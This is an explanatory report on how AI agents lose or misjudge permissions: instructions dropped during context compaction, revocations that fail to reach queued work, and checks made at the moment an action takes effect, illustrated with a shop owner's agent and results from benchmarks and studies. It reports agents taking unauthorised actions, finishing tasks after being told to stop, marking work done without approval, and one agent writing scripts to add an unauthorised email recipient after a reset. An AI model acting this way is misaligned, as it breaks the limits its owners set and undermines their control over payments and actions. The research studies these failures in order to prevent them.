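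This suggests a general preference for limiting an agent to what a current record permits, rather than letting it do anything the record doesn't forbid. Losing an entry then stops the agent from doing something it was allowed to do, instead of letting it do something it was forbidden to do.

### Restating the terms after compaction

If a restriction has to remain an instruction, the software can repeat it after each compaction. Users can't be expected to repeat it themselves, because they often don't know that compaction has happened.

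Asking for better summaries helped only a little. When Wang and colleagues told the models to preserve every lasting instruction from the user, retention in chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

Keeping a separate list of the user's instructions worked far better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and added any lasting instruction to the list, which the software attached to the summary after compaction. The list captured 90.3% of the instructions in chats, 93.7% in tool-use conversations and 95.1% in research. In the two-answer test, the agent then complied 93% to 96% of the time, compared with about 54% with the summary alone. Reading a chat with about 257 user messages took the model no more than 13 seconds.

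The list was weakest on restrictions on actions, which matter most to the shop owner. It captured 88% of them overall and 83% in chats. It also missed some instructions by design, because Wang and colleagues told the small model to leave out anything that might not last.

Their method has a bigger gap concerning how long a restriction should last. The small model adds new instructions and skips duplicates, but Wang and colleagues describe no step for removing one. If the owner told the agent in week three that it could now send thank-you notes without showing her, the list might contain both this permission and the earlier restriction, with nothing to show that one had replaced the other. Without each instruction's date and scope, and a link to any later message that changed it, a list like this would make every restriction permanent.

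### Treating a reset as a new session

Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, proposes treating each context reset or compaction as the start of a new session for permissions. The platform would keep an official record of the task, including who approved it, which actions are allowed and when the approval expires. The agent could read this record but not change it. After a compaction, the platform would reload the record and compare it with current permissions before letting the agent use any tool. If the record was missing or the approval had expired, the agent would stop and report how far it had got.

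This amounts to a change-triggered check in which the change is to the agent's own memory. It would also catch a revocation made after the original conversation, which a summary of that conversation could not include.

Zava acknowledges the drawback of a visible pause whenever the platform can't establish what the agent may do. These pauses would be too disruptive if the platform asked a person each time. In Salle and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.3-Codex went through about 28 compactions per run at the lowest threshold, and an owner who had to reapprove the job 28 times would soon stop reading the requests. The proposal works because software checks the record and asks the owner only if the record doesn't cover the next action. Someone still has to write that record, which is difficult in the same ways as writing Santos-Grueiro's contracts for coding tasks.

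The evidence that resets need this treatment is thin. Zava cites an incident that OpenAI dates to 17 October 2026. An agent's context was reset during a task, and the agent then turned to an unrelated and malicious email task. It wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing message but never ran them. As Zava says, one case can't show how often this happens.

Zava's advice on testing is useful whatever remedy a developer chooses. The developer should force a reset partway through a long job, just before the agent uses a tool, and see what it tries to do, then repeat the test after withdrawing a permission. One forced compaction might have revealed the problem that Yue could not have found in weeks with a small inbox.

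### Forgetting without compaction

An agent can also overlook an instruction that is still in its context. Wang and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on uncompacted tool-use conversations. The model chose the compliant answer 46% of the time without the instruction and 65% of the time with the instruction at the start of the conversation. When they gave it a summary instead, followed by the instruction immediately before the question, it complied about 98% of the time.

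OpenAI found a similar problem in its own models, which were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). The company had paused internal access to a model designed to work for very long periods because of unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, it trained the model to remember instructions, among other changes, and it reports that the model then stayed aligned for longer.

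OpenAI gives no figures for this improvement and doesn't say whether the model lost instructions because of compaction or just because the runs were long. The result suggests that developers can train models to retain instructions better, which would help with restrictions that no saved rule can express. An agent would still need an outside record, because better memory can't help with a revocation it never received.

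### Who should bear the loss

Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and blamed her overconfidence. In *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, Ahmed (2026) asked whether the user, the developer or a lack of regulation is responsible in such cases.

When an agent loses an owner's restriction during compaction, the cheapest cost avoider argument points to the developer. For unspoken changes of mind, it pointed to the owner, who could have prevented the loss with one message. Here she has already stated the restriction, and she usually can't see that it is missing. The developer decides when compaction happens and what the summary must contain, and can attach a list of restrictions using a few seconds of computing time.

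A developer could reply that it warned users and gave them a better tool, as Anthropic does with its saved rules. That is a reasonable defence against a professional programmer who ignored the warning, but a much weaker one against a shopkeeper who typed a plain instruction into a chat window, saw the agent obey it for six weeks, and had no reason to think the agent would need to be told again.

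## Whether agents recognise that a permission has ended

An agent can have the shop owner's exact words and still misjudge them. To recognise that a permission has ended, it has to understand what she allowed and then notice that she no longer allows it. An agent that oversteps a permission given five minutes ago is unlikely to do better with one that ended last month, so tests of recent permissions are a reasonable place to start.

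### Limits that still stand

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built the benchmark AuthorizationBench from 44 real cases in which an agent did more than its instructions allowed. They found the cases in news reports, online forums, legal documents and research papers, and expanded them into 286 tasks. Each task specifies the instruction, what counts as completing it, and which actions the user has not authorised. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent may read the forum, but the user hasn't said that it may post there under the user's name. The posting tool is switched on, so only the agent's own judgement can prevent a post.

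The researchers ran every task with four models, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both at high effort in OpenAI's agent software.

More reasoning made almost no difference on average to the rate of unauthorised actions, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. With more reasoning, the rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5. Completed runs were no safer than the rest. Agents completed 92.2% of the tasks, and 19.1% of the completed runs included an unauthorised action.

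Innocent pressures, such as a shortcut that saved a few steps, led agents to overstep more often than attacks did. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped 23.5% of the time under innocent pressure and 17.6% of the time when an outsider had planted malicious text. A permission that has ended is also an innocent pressure, since nobody is trying to trick the agent.

Zhang and colleagues sort the pressures into 14 kinds, several of which concern time:

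- An expired instruction from an earlier conversation still looks applicable, although the agent could find a fact showing that circumstances have changed.
- Information from another session looks relevant, and the agent relies on it instead of checking the current one.
- Software now works differently, but its documentation describes the old version.
- Social cues show that an action is no longer appropriate, although the instruction reads as it did before.

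The owner's invoice permission in week seven resembles the first of these. But the study gives no separate rate for each kind of pressure, so the 19.2% doesn't measure how often agents act on permissions that have ended. The runs also stopped after five minutes, and the simulated user never changed its mind.

An agent with a standing permission gets many chances to overstep it. The researchers repeated 30 of the tasks three times with each combination of model, effort and program. The agent overstepped at least once in three attempts in 24.3% of cases. The figure would have been about 47% if each run had an independent 19.2% risk of overstepping. So agents seem to fail repeatedly on the same tasks, and one that misreads the owner's limit this week will probably misread it next week.

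Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that did not. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that asking caused the improvement. Agents may have asked more often where the limit was easy to see. In 214 of the 313 runs where the agent both asked a question and overstepped, it asked only after its first unauthorised action. The simulated user was better than most real users, because it replied whenever the agent asked, never got tired, and had instructions to refuse every unauthorised proposal.

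### Two histories and one revocation

Revocation is harder to judge than a fresh limit, because its effect can depend on how the agent came to have the permission. In an example from Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, an agent schedules a data export that it is allowed to make. Before the export runs, the organisation withdraws its grant to the agent's manager. Whether the export should still go ahead depends on which of two things happened earlier:

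- If the organisation gave permission only to the manager, who passed it on to the agent, the agent's permission ends with the manager's and the export must not run.
- If the organisation also gave the agent permission directly, that grant survives and the export may run.

The day before the revocation, the manager and the agent have the same permissions in both cases. A list of current permissions would therefore be identical, and nobody could use it to work out what should happen to the export.

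The shop would have the same problem if the bookkeeper left. Suppose the owner had put the bookkeeper in charge of payments, and the bookkeeper had told the agent to pay a second supplier. The agent's permission to pay that supplier ends when the bookkeeper's authority does. Its permission to pay the first supplier continues because it came from the owner. If the agent recorded only that it "may pay both suppliers", it can't tell which permission has ended.

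Choi and colleagues calculated how much a system has to remember to get such cases right. Let N be the number of people and agents, apart from the owner, who might hold a particular permission. If nobody can ever revoke it, the system needs one yes-or-no entry for each of them, saying whether they have it. Once revocation is possible, it must also know who gave the permission to whom. Each of the N could have received it from the owner or from any of the other N − 1, so under the simplest rules there are N possible givers for each of N possible recipients:

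entries without revocation = N

entries with revocation = N²

For ten people and agents, that is 10 entries or 100. A database can easily hold 100 entries, but a summary written to keep a task going will probably omit most of them. The paper also proves that at least 2^(N(N−1)/2) histories can give people the same permissions today and still require different answers after some later revocation. When N is ten, that is about 35 trillion histories.

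The benchmark consists of pairs like the two exports, and a model gets credit for a pair only if it answers both halves correctly. Four open-weight models received an extract of the events, up to 256 tokens long, and got between 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right. When the researchers added a trusted, up-to-date decision on whether the action was permitted, the scores rose to 15 or 16. Every model scored 0 when given a dummy lookup that returned no useful information.

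The high scores show that models will use a correct answer when given one, but not that they could have worked it out themselves. The low scores don't prove that models reason badly about revocation, because a short extract may not contain the fact that matters. In a separate test with GPT-5.6, the extracts for the two halves of each pair were identical, so it was impossible to answer both correctly. When given the full history instead, GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right.

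A capable model can therefore work out what a revocation does if it has the whole history. An agent that has worked for weeks will often have only its own notes. Choi and colleagues tested this by having two models keep a running record as events arrived, with enough room to store every grant that mattered. Each then answered questions on 96 pairs, once from its own notes and once from an exact record:

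| Model | Pairs correct from an exact record | Pairs correct from its own notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 94 | 57 |
| Gemma 4 | 88 | 61 |

Gemma's notes sometimes kept a permission that someone had passed on but left out the earlier grant it depended on. If that grant was later revoked, nothing in the notes would link the revocation to the permission. Gemma also made mistakes when its notes contained the information it needed. For permissions with expiry dates, the notes were sufficient for the test questions in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly.

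An agent's notes can also seem to record a permission that nobody gave. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) describes an agent that copies a category from a company's business software into its memory, and the category later makes an unauthorised request look valid. At the shop, the accounting program might file a company under "approved vendors" because the shop once bought tape from it. If the agent noted that label, it could later mistake the label for the owner's permission to pay the company.

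A note that was accurate when an agent wrote it can become outdated without its wording changing. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, a 2026 study of memories that one agent inherits from another, bases its test on this by keeping the stored line the same whether or not a newer record has replaced its source. The agent can't tell from the note alone whether it is still current, so it has to check the source.

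### What a revocation has to reach

Suppose the owner now tells the agent to stop paying the supplier, and the agent stops. A transfer may still be waiting in the bank's queue, a subagent may be working through a batch of invoices with permission it received last week, and a scheduled task may be due on Friday. In the research they surveyed, Ding and colleagues found many methods for granting and checking an agent's permissions, but almost none for withdrawing them while the agent is working.

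Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs that something has stopped can mislead. A service that confirms a cancellation may only be confirming that it will attempt one. Work that a program sent elsewhere can continue after the program closes. If a company cancels an access token, actions that another service has already accepted may no longer need it. All three signs can appear while a remote program still has everything it needs to complete a payment.

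Their proposal is to stop all the work that depends on a particular grant. Applied to the shop, it would go roughly like this:

1. A central record marks the owner's permission as ended, so that nobody can pass it on or issue new access under it.
2. Every service that could act on the permission, such as the bank, begins refusing actions that rely on it.
3. Each service accounts for the work it already had, including queued transfers, scheduled tasks and access held by subagents.
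4. The system compares what each service sent with what the others received. A payment order on its way from one service to another might otherwise appear in neither queue.
5. The system reports that the work has stopped only when it has accounted for everything.

If the system can't find out from a service what happened to a transfer, it reports the result as "indeterminate" and doesn't treat a long wait without a reply as success. The message "one transfer of $1,900 may still go out" is much more useful to the owner than "cancelled", because she can then ring the bank.

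Withdrawing a permission should stop only the work that depends on it. A subagent might be paying one invoice under the owner's permission and another under the bookkeeper's. If the owner withdraws only her permission, the second payment should continue. Zhu and Wang allow this only if the system explicitly moves the work to the remaining permission. Otherwise, a subagent could keep using the withdrawn permission because it also held a valid one for something else.

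Some effects will already be under way when the owner says "stop". If the bank accepted the transfer before it began refusing requests, the payment stands, and recovering the money is a separate task. The system should therefore list what it prevented separately from what it was too late to prevent.

In small scripted tests with simulated services, late actions still went through when the software only sent a cancellation or only marked the permission as ended. Once the software also made the services check whether the permission was still in force, they refused those actions. The method needs the cooperation of every service that could act. If a bank offered no way to query or block a pending transfer, the owner could never tell whether it had been stopped.

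Sending an agent a message to stop is less reliable than using software to cut it off. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, which tested older models, Munirathinam (2026) found that some agents acknowledged a request to stop but finished the task anyway, while software that cut the agent off worked in all 120 trials.

### Checking at the moment of effect

An agent usually checks a permission, prepares an action and carries it out later. If the owner revokes the permission after the check, the agent may act on an outdated result. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes an agent preparing to release some software. The owner withdraws the only approval, but the software and its destination stay the same, so a service that checks only for changes to those two things will still release it.

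The paper examines 17 security flaws that the makers of Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code have since fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent did. For example, one product showed the user a command but hid part of it. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a relevant change, such as when a user approved a script and someone rewrote it before it ran. Judging by these cases, approvals that never covered the action are at least as serious a problem as outdated ones, although published flaws aren't a representative sample.

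The service that makes an action final can prevent this by checking the permission in the same step. For the supplier's $1,900, the payment service would confirm that the owner's permission is still in force, that it covers this amount and account, and that the facts it rested on are still true. If the service checked first and paid a minute later, the owner could revoke the permission during that minute.

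All of these answers must come from the same permission. Suppose the owner approves a payment to the supplier's old account. The supplier changes banks, so she approves payment to the new account, then withdraws that second approval. A badly written program could check whether any approval is still in force and find the one for the old account, then check whether any approval names the current account and find the one she withdrew. Both checks would pass, even though she has no approval in force for sending money to the new account.

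For the same reason, the simulated trading agent's numbered "authority epoch" isn't enough by itself. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* points out that an unchanged epoch number doesn't prove that the approval for a particular request still holds.

The check is harder when one company records the approval and another makes the payment. The approving company can issue a pass that works once, for one exact action, and expires soon afterwards. In the basic version, revoking the approval doesn't cancel a pass already issued, so it can still be used against the owner's wishes until it expires. A pass that lasts 30 seconds would therefore suit a payment better than one that lasts a day.

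Unlike the rabbis' messenger, an agent that hasn't heard of a cancellation does little harm if its permission is checked when the action takes effect. For example, a bank that makes this check will refuse a payment whose authorisation has been cancelled.

### Whether agents notice

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice when a permission ends during a task. Five models worked on 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. In some runs the agent received no signal, in others a factual notice arrived with the result of its preparations, and in others it had a tool for looking up the current status.

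The table shows how often each model completed the task by taking an unauthorised action when nothing in the software prevented it. Claude Fable 5 has smaller totals because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some of its runs.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
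| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

The "no signal" column overstates how badly the agents did, because in 22 of the 36 cases they had no way to learn about the change. In the other 14, they could have found it with their ordinary tools for reading information. GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 of those 14 cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 9.

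Notices worked very well for the three strongest models. The status tool worked well only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in 12. So a developer who gives the shop's agent a page listing the owner's current permissions can't assume the agent will check it before paying. It would be safer to put the current status in the reply the agent gets when it prepares a payment.

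In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent the final action together with the preparations, so the notice came too late.

Ordinary success scores can hide this problem. In customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, such as changing an address, the owner withdrew the agent's permission just before the first change. Four of the models still made the change in every unprotected run, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it checked only whether the database ended up as expected.

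When a service refuses an action, an agent can still turn to a fallback named in its instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each fixed bugs in a program and then tried to publish the result, after the owner had withdrawn approval without telling them. When the publishing service didn't check for approval, all 12 attempts succeeded. When it did check, none succeeded, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent instead published to a test site, which the instructions had named as a fallback and given separate permission to use. The shop owner could also provide a fallback, by telling the agent to refer a payment to the bookkeeper if the bank refuses it.

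An enforced check stops unauthorised actions without improving the agent's understanding of its permissions. In one *ResidualAuth* experiment, Qwen attempted eight unauthorised actions in 128 trials when the software only advised it, and all eight took effect. In another 128 trials with an enforced check, it again made eight attempts, but none took effect. Its answers about what it was allowed to do were equally poor in both sets of trials.

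### Corrections that don't stick

Owners often revoke a permission informally, by objecting while the agent is working ("no, leave that alone"). Much of the evidence that coding agents ignore such corrections comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects. The sessions took place between September 2024 and April 2026, and the developers had made the logs public.

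The researchers used GPT-5.4 to find points where a developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of them and judged 93% to be genuine.

Agents broke an explicit instruction about how to do the work in 38.3% of the episodes. Some kept marking tasks as finished without the approval the developer had asked for, even after repeated complaints. Agents also sometimes overreached by treating a question for discussion as permission to change the code, or a narrow request as permission to do much broader work.

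Tang and colleagues attribute only 4.3% of all episodes to the agent losing earlier context, including instructions that disappear in compaction. They attribute 73.7% of the broken instructions to agents that had received the instruction clearly and didn't follow it. These attributions are uncertain, because the model's judgements about causes matched the experts' only 72% of the time, and a log may not show that compaction took place. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that better memory would fix only a minority of these failures.

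Only 9.3% of all episodes in the study had a visible resolution, and in the rest the log doesn't show what happened next. In 91.5% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected, which is evidence that corrections can work. Agents corrected themselves in only 3.0%. That figure is bound to be low because the researchers found the episodes by looking for complaints, so an agent that caught its own mistake before anyone complained would rarely be included.

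Most of the episodes wasted the developer's time and weakened their trust without damaging anything. Eleven caused damage that was hard to reverse, and most of those involved an agent crossing an explicit limit, such as finalising a release without confirmation. Problems became less frequent over the period, but broken instructions made up a growing share of them. Agents may be improving faster at writing code than at following developers' instructions.

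A correction should also carry over to the next job. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, tested this with corrections from real coding sessions. They built 19 new tasks in which an earlier correction applied, such as to delete temporary files before finishing, and made 29 checks on the work of six models. The agents' compliance depended on how they received the old corrections:

| What the agent had | Checks it passed |
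|---|---|
| No record of the corrections | 31.6% |
| A memory tool that retrieved past corrections | 42.5% |
| Only the corrections relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All the corrections, written out as rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, with software checking the work against them | 70.1% |

Agents still failed 45% of the checks when they were given every correction in writing. In some failures, the agent acknowledged the correction, or even repeated it in its plan, and then didn't act on it. The sample is small, and many of the checks concerned tidiness or style, which an agent may take less seriously than an instruction about money. But the results fit those of Tang and colleagues, who also found that agents often failed to follow instructions they had.

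Zhou and colleagues then built a system that turns each lasting correction into a rule with a stated scope and, where possible, an automatic check. The system revises or replaces rules when the user says something new, and deletes one only when the user explicitly takes it back. Wang and colleagues' list of instructions had no step for removing anything. In one set of tests with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the user's preferences in 39.2% of checks with this system and 81.5% with the best alternative. This is a big improvement, but the failure rate is still too high for a payment system.

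Agents fail by doing too little as well as by doing too much. *Harness-IF* (2026), a test of how well coding agents follow instructions, found that they broke 20.8% of the rules that forbade or capped something and 23.8% of the rules that required something. An owner who replaces a permission with a new arrangement has to worry about both, because she may give the agent a prohibition, such as "stop paying the supplier", and a requirement, such as "send new invoices to the bookkeeper".

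### How much each rule leaves to the agent

An agent that presumes a permission continues has to learn when it is revoked, but it needn't guess whether the owner has changed her mind. With a separate record, the agent mostly doesn't have to keep track of revocations itself. If the bank checks the record before every transfer, a revocation takes effect even when the agent has forgotten it, overlooked it or never received it.

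However, the owner's revocation has to get into the record. If she types "leave the supplier for now" into the chat and the agent has to decide whether this is a revocation, the rule again depends on the agent's judgement. A stop button that writes directly to the record avoids this. When she uses the chat instead, the agent could pause payments at once and ask what she meant, since it is easier to restart a payment than to recover one.

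Periodic reconfirmation needs the least judgement, provided the payment service checks the date itself. Gemma had trouble with expiry dates even when its notes were good enough, which is another reason not to leave that check to the model. If the agent passes a permission to a subagent, the passed permission must also expire no later than the original.

The change-triggered check depends on the agent more than the other checks do. Many changes, such as the damage to the stock, may never be recorded, so the agent has to come across the change itself and recognise that it matters.

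Santos-Grueiro's experiment tested only part of that ability. The strongest models responded well to a notice, but their instructions had stated that the approval depended on certain conditions. Nobody has told the shop's agent that the invoice permission depends on who does the bookkeeping. AuthorizationBench includes situations that call for this kind of inference, but without separate results for them, there is little evidence on how well agents would do. Until there is, developers would be wise to have software detect whatever changes it can and notify the agent, and not to rely on the agent noticing changes by itself.

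All three rules need a more detailed record than a list of current permissions. In light of *ResidualAuth*, the record has to include who gave each permission and which other grants depend on it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* adds when each permission was approved and last checked, how often the agent has used it, and whether it has been revoked. The number of uses matters because an action that is acceptable as the first step of a job may not be acceptable as the fiftieth.

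The record could also hold the owner's approval of each customer email, so that the shop's email service refused to send any other text.

When a service can't reach the record it relies on, the safe response is to refuse, so an outage on a Friday evening could delay the wages of eight employees whose payments nobody has questioned. The owner could decide in advance which payments may go ahead on the last known answer, and for how long. The owner could sensibly include wages to the usual accounts, but not a first payment to a new account.
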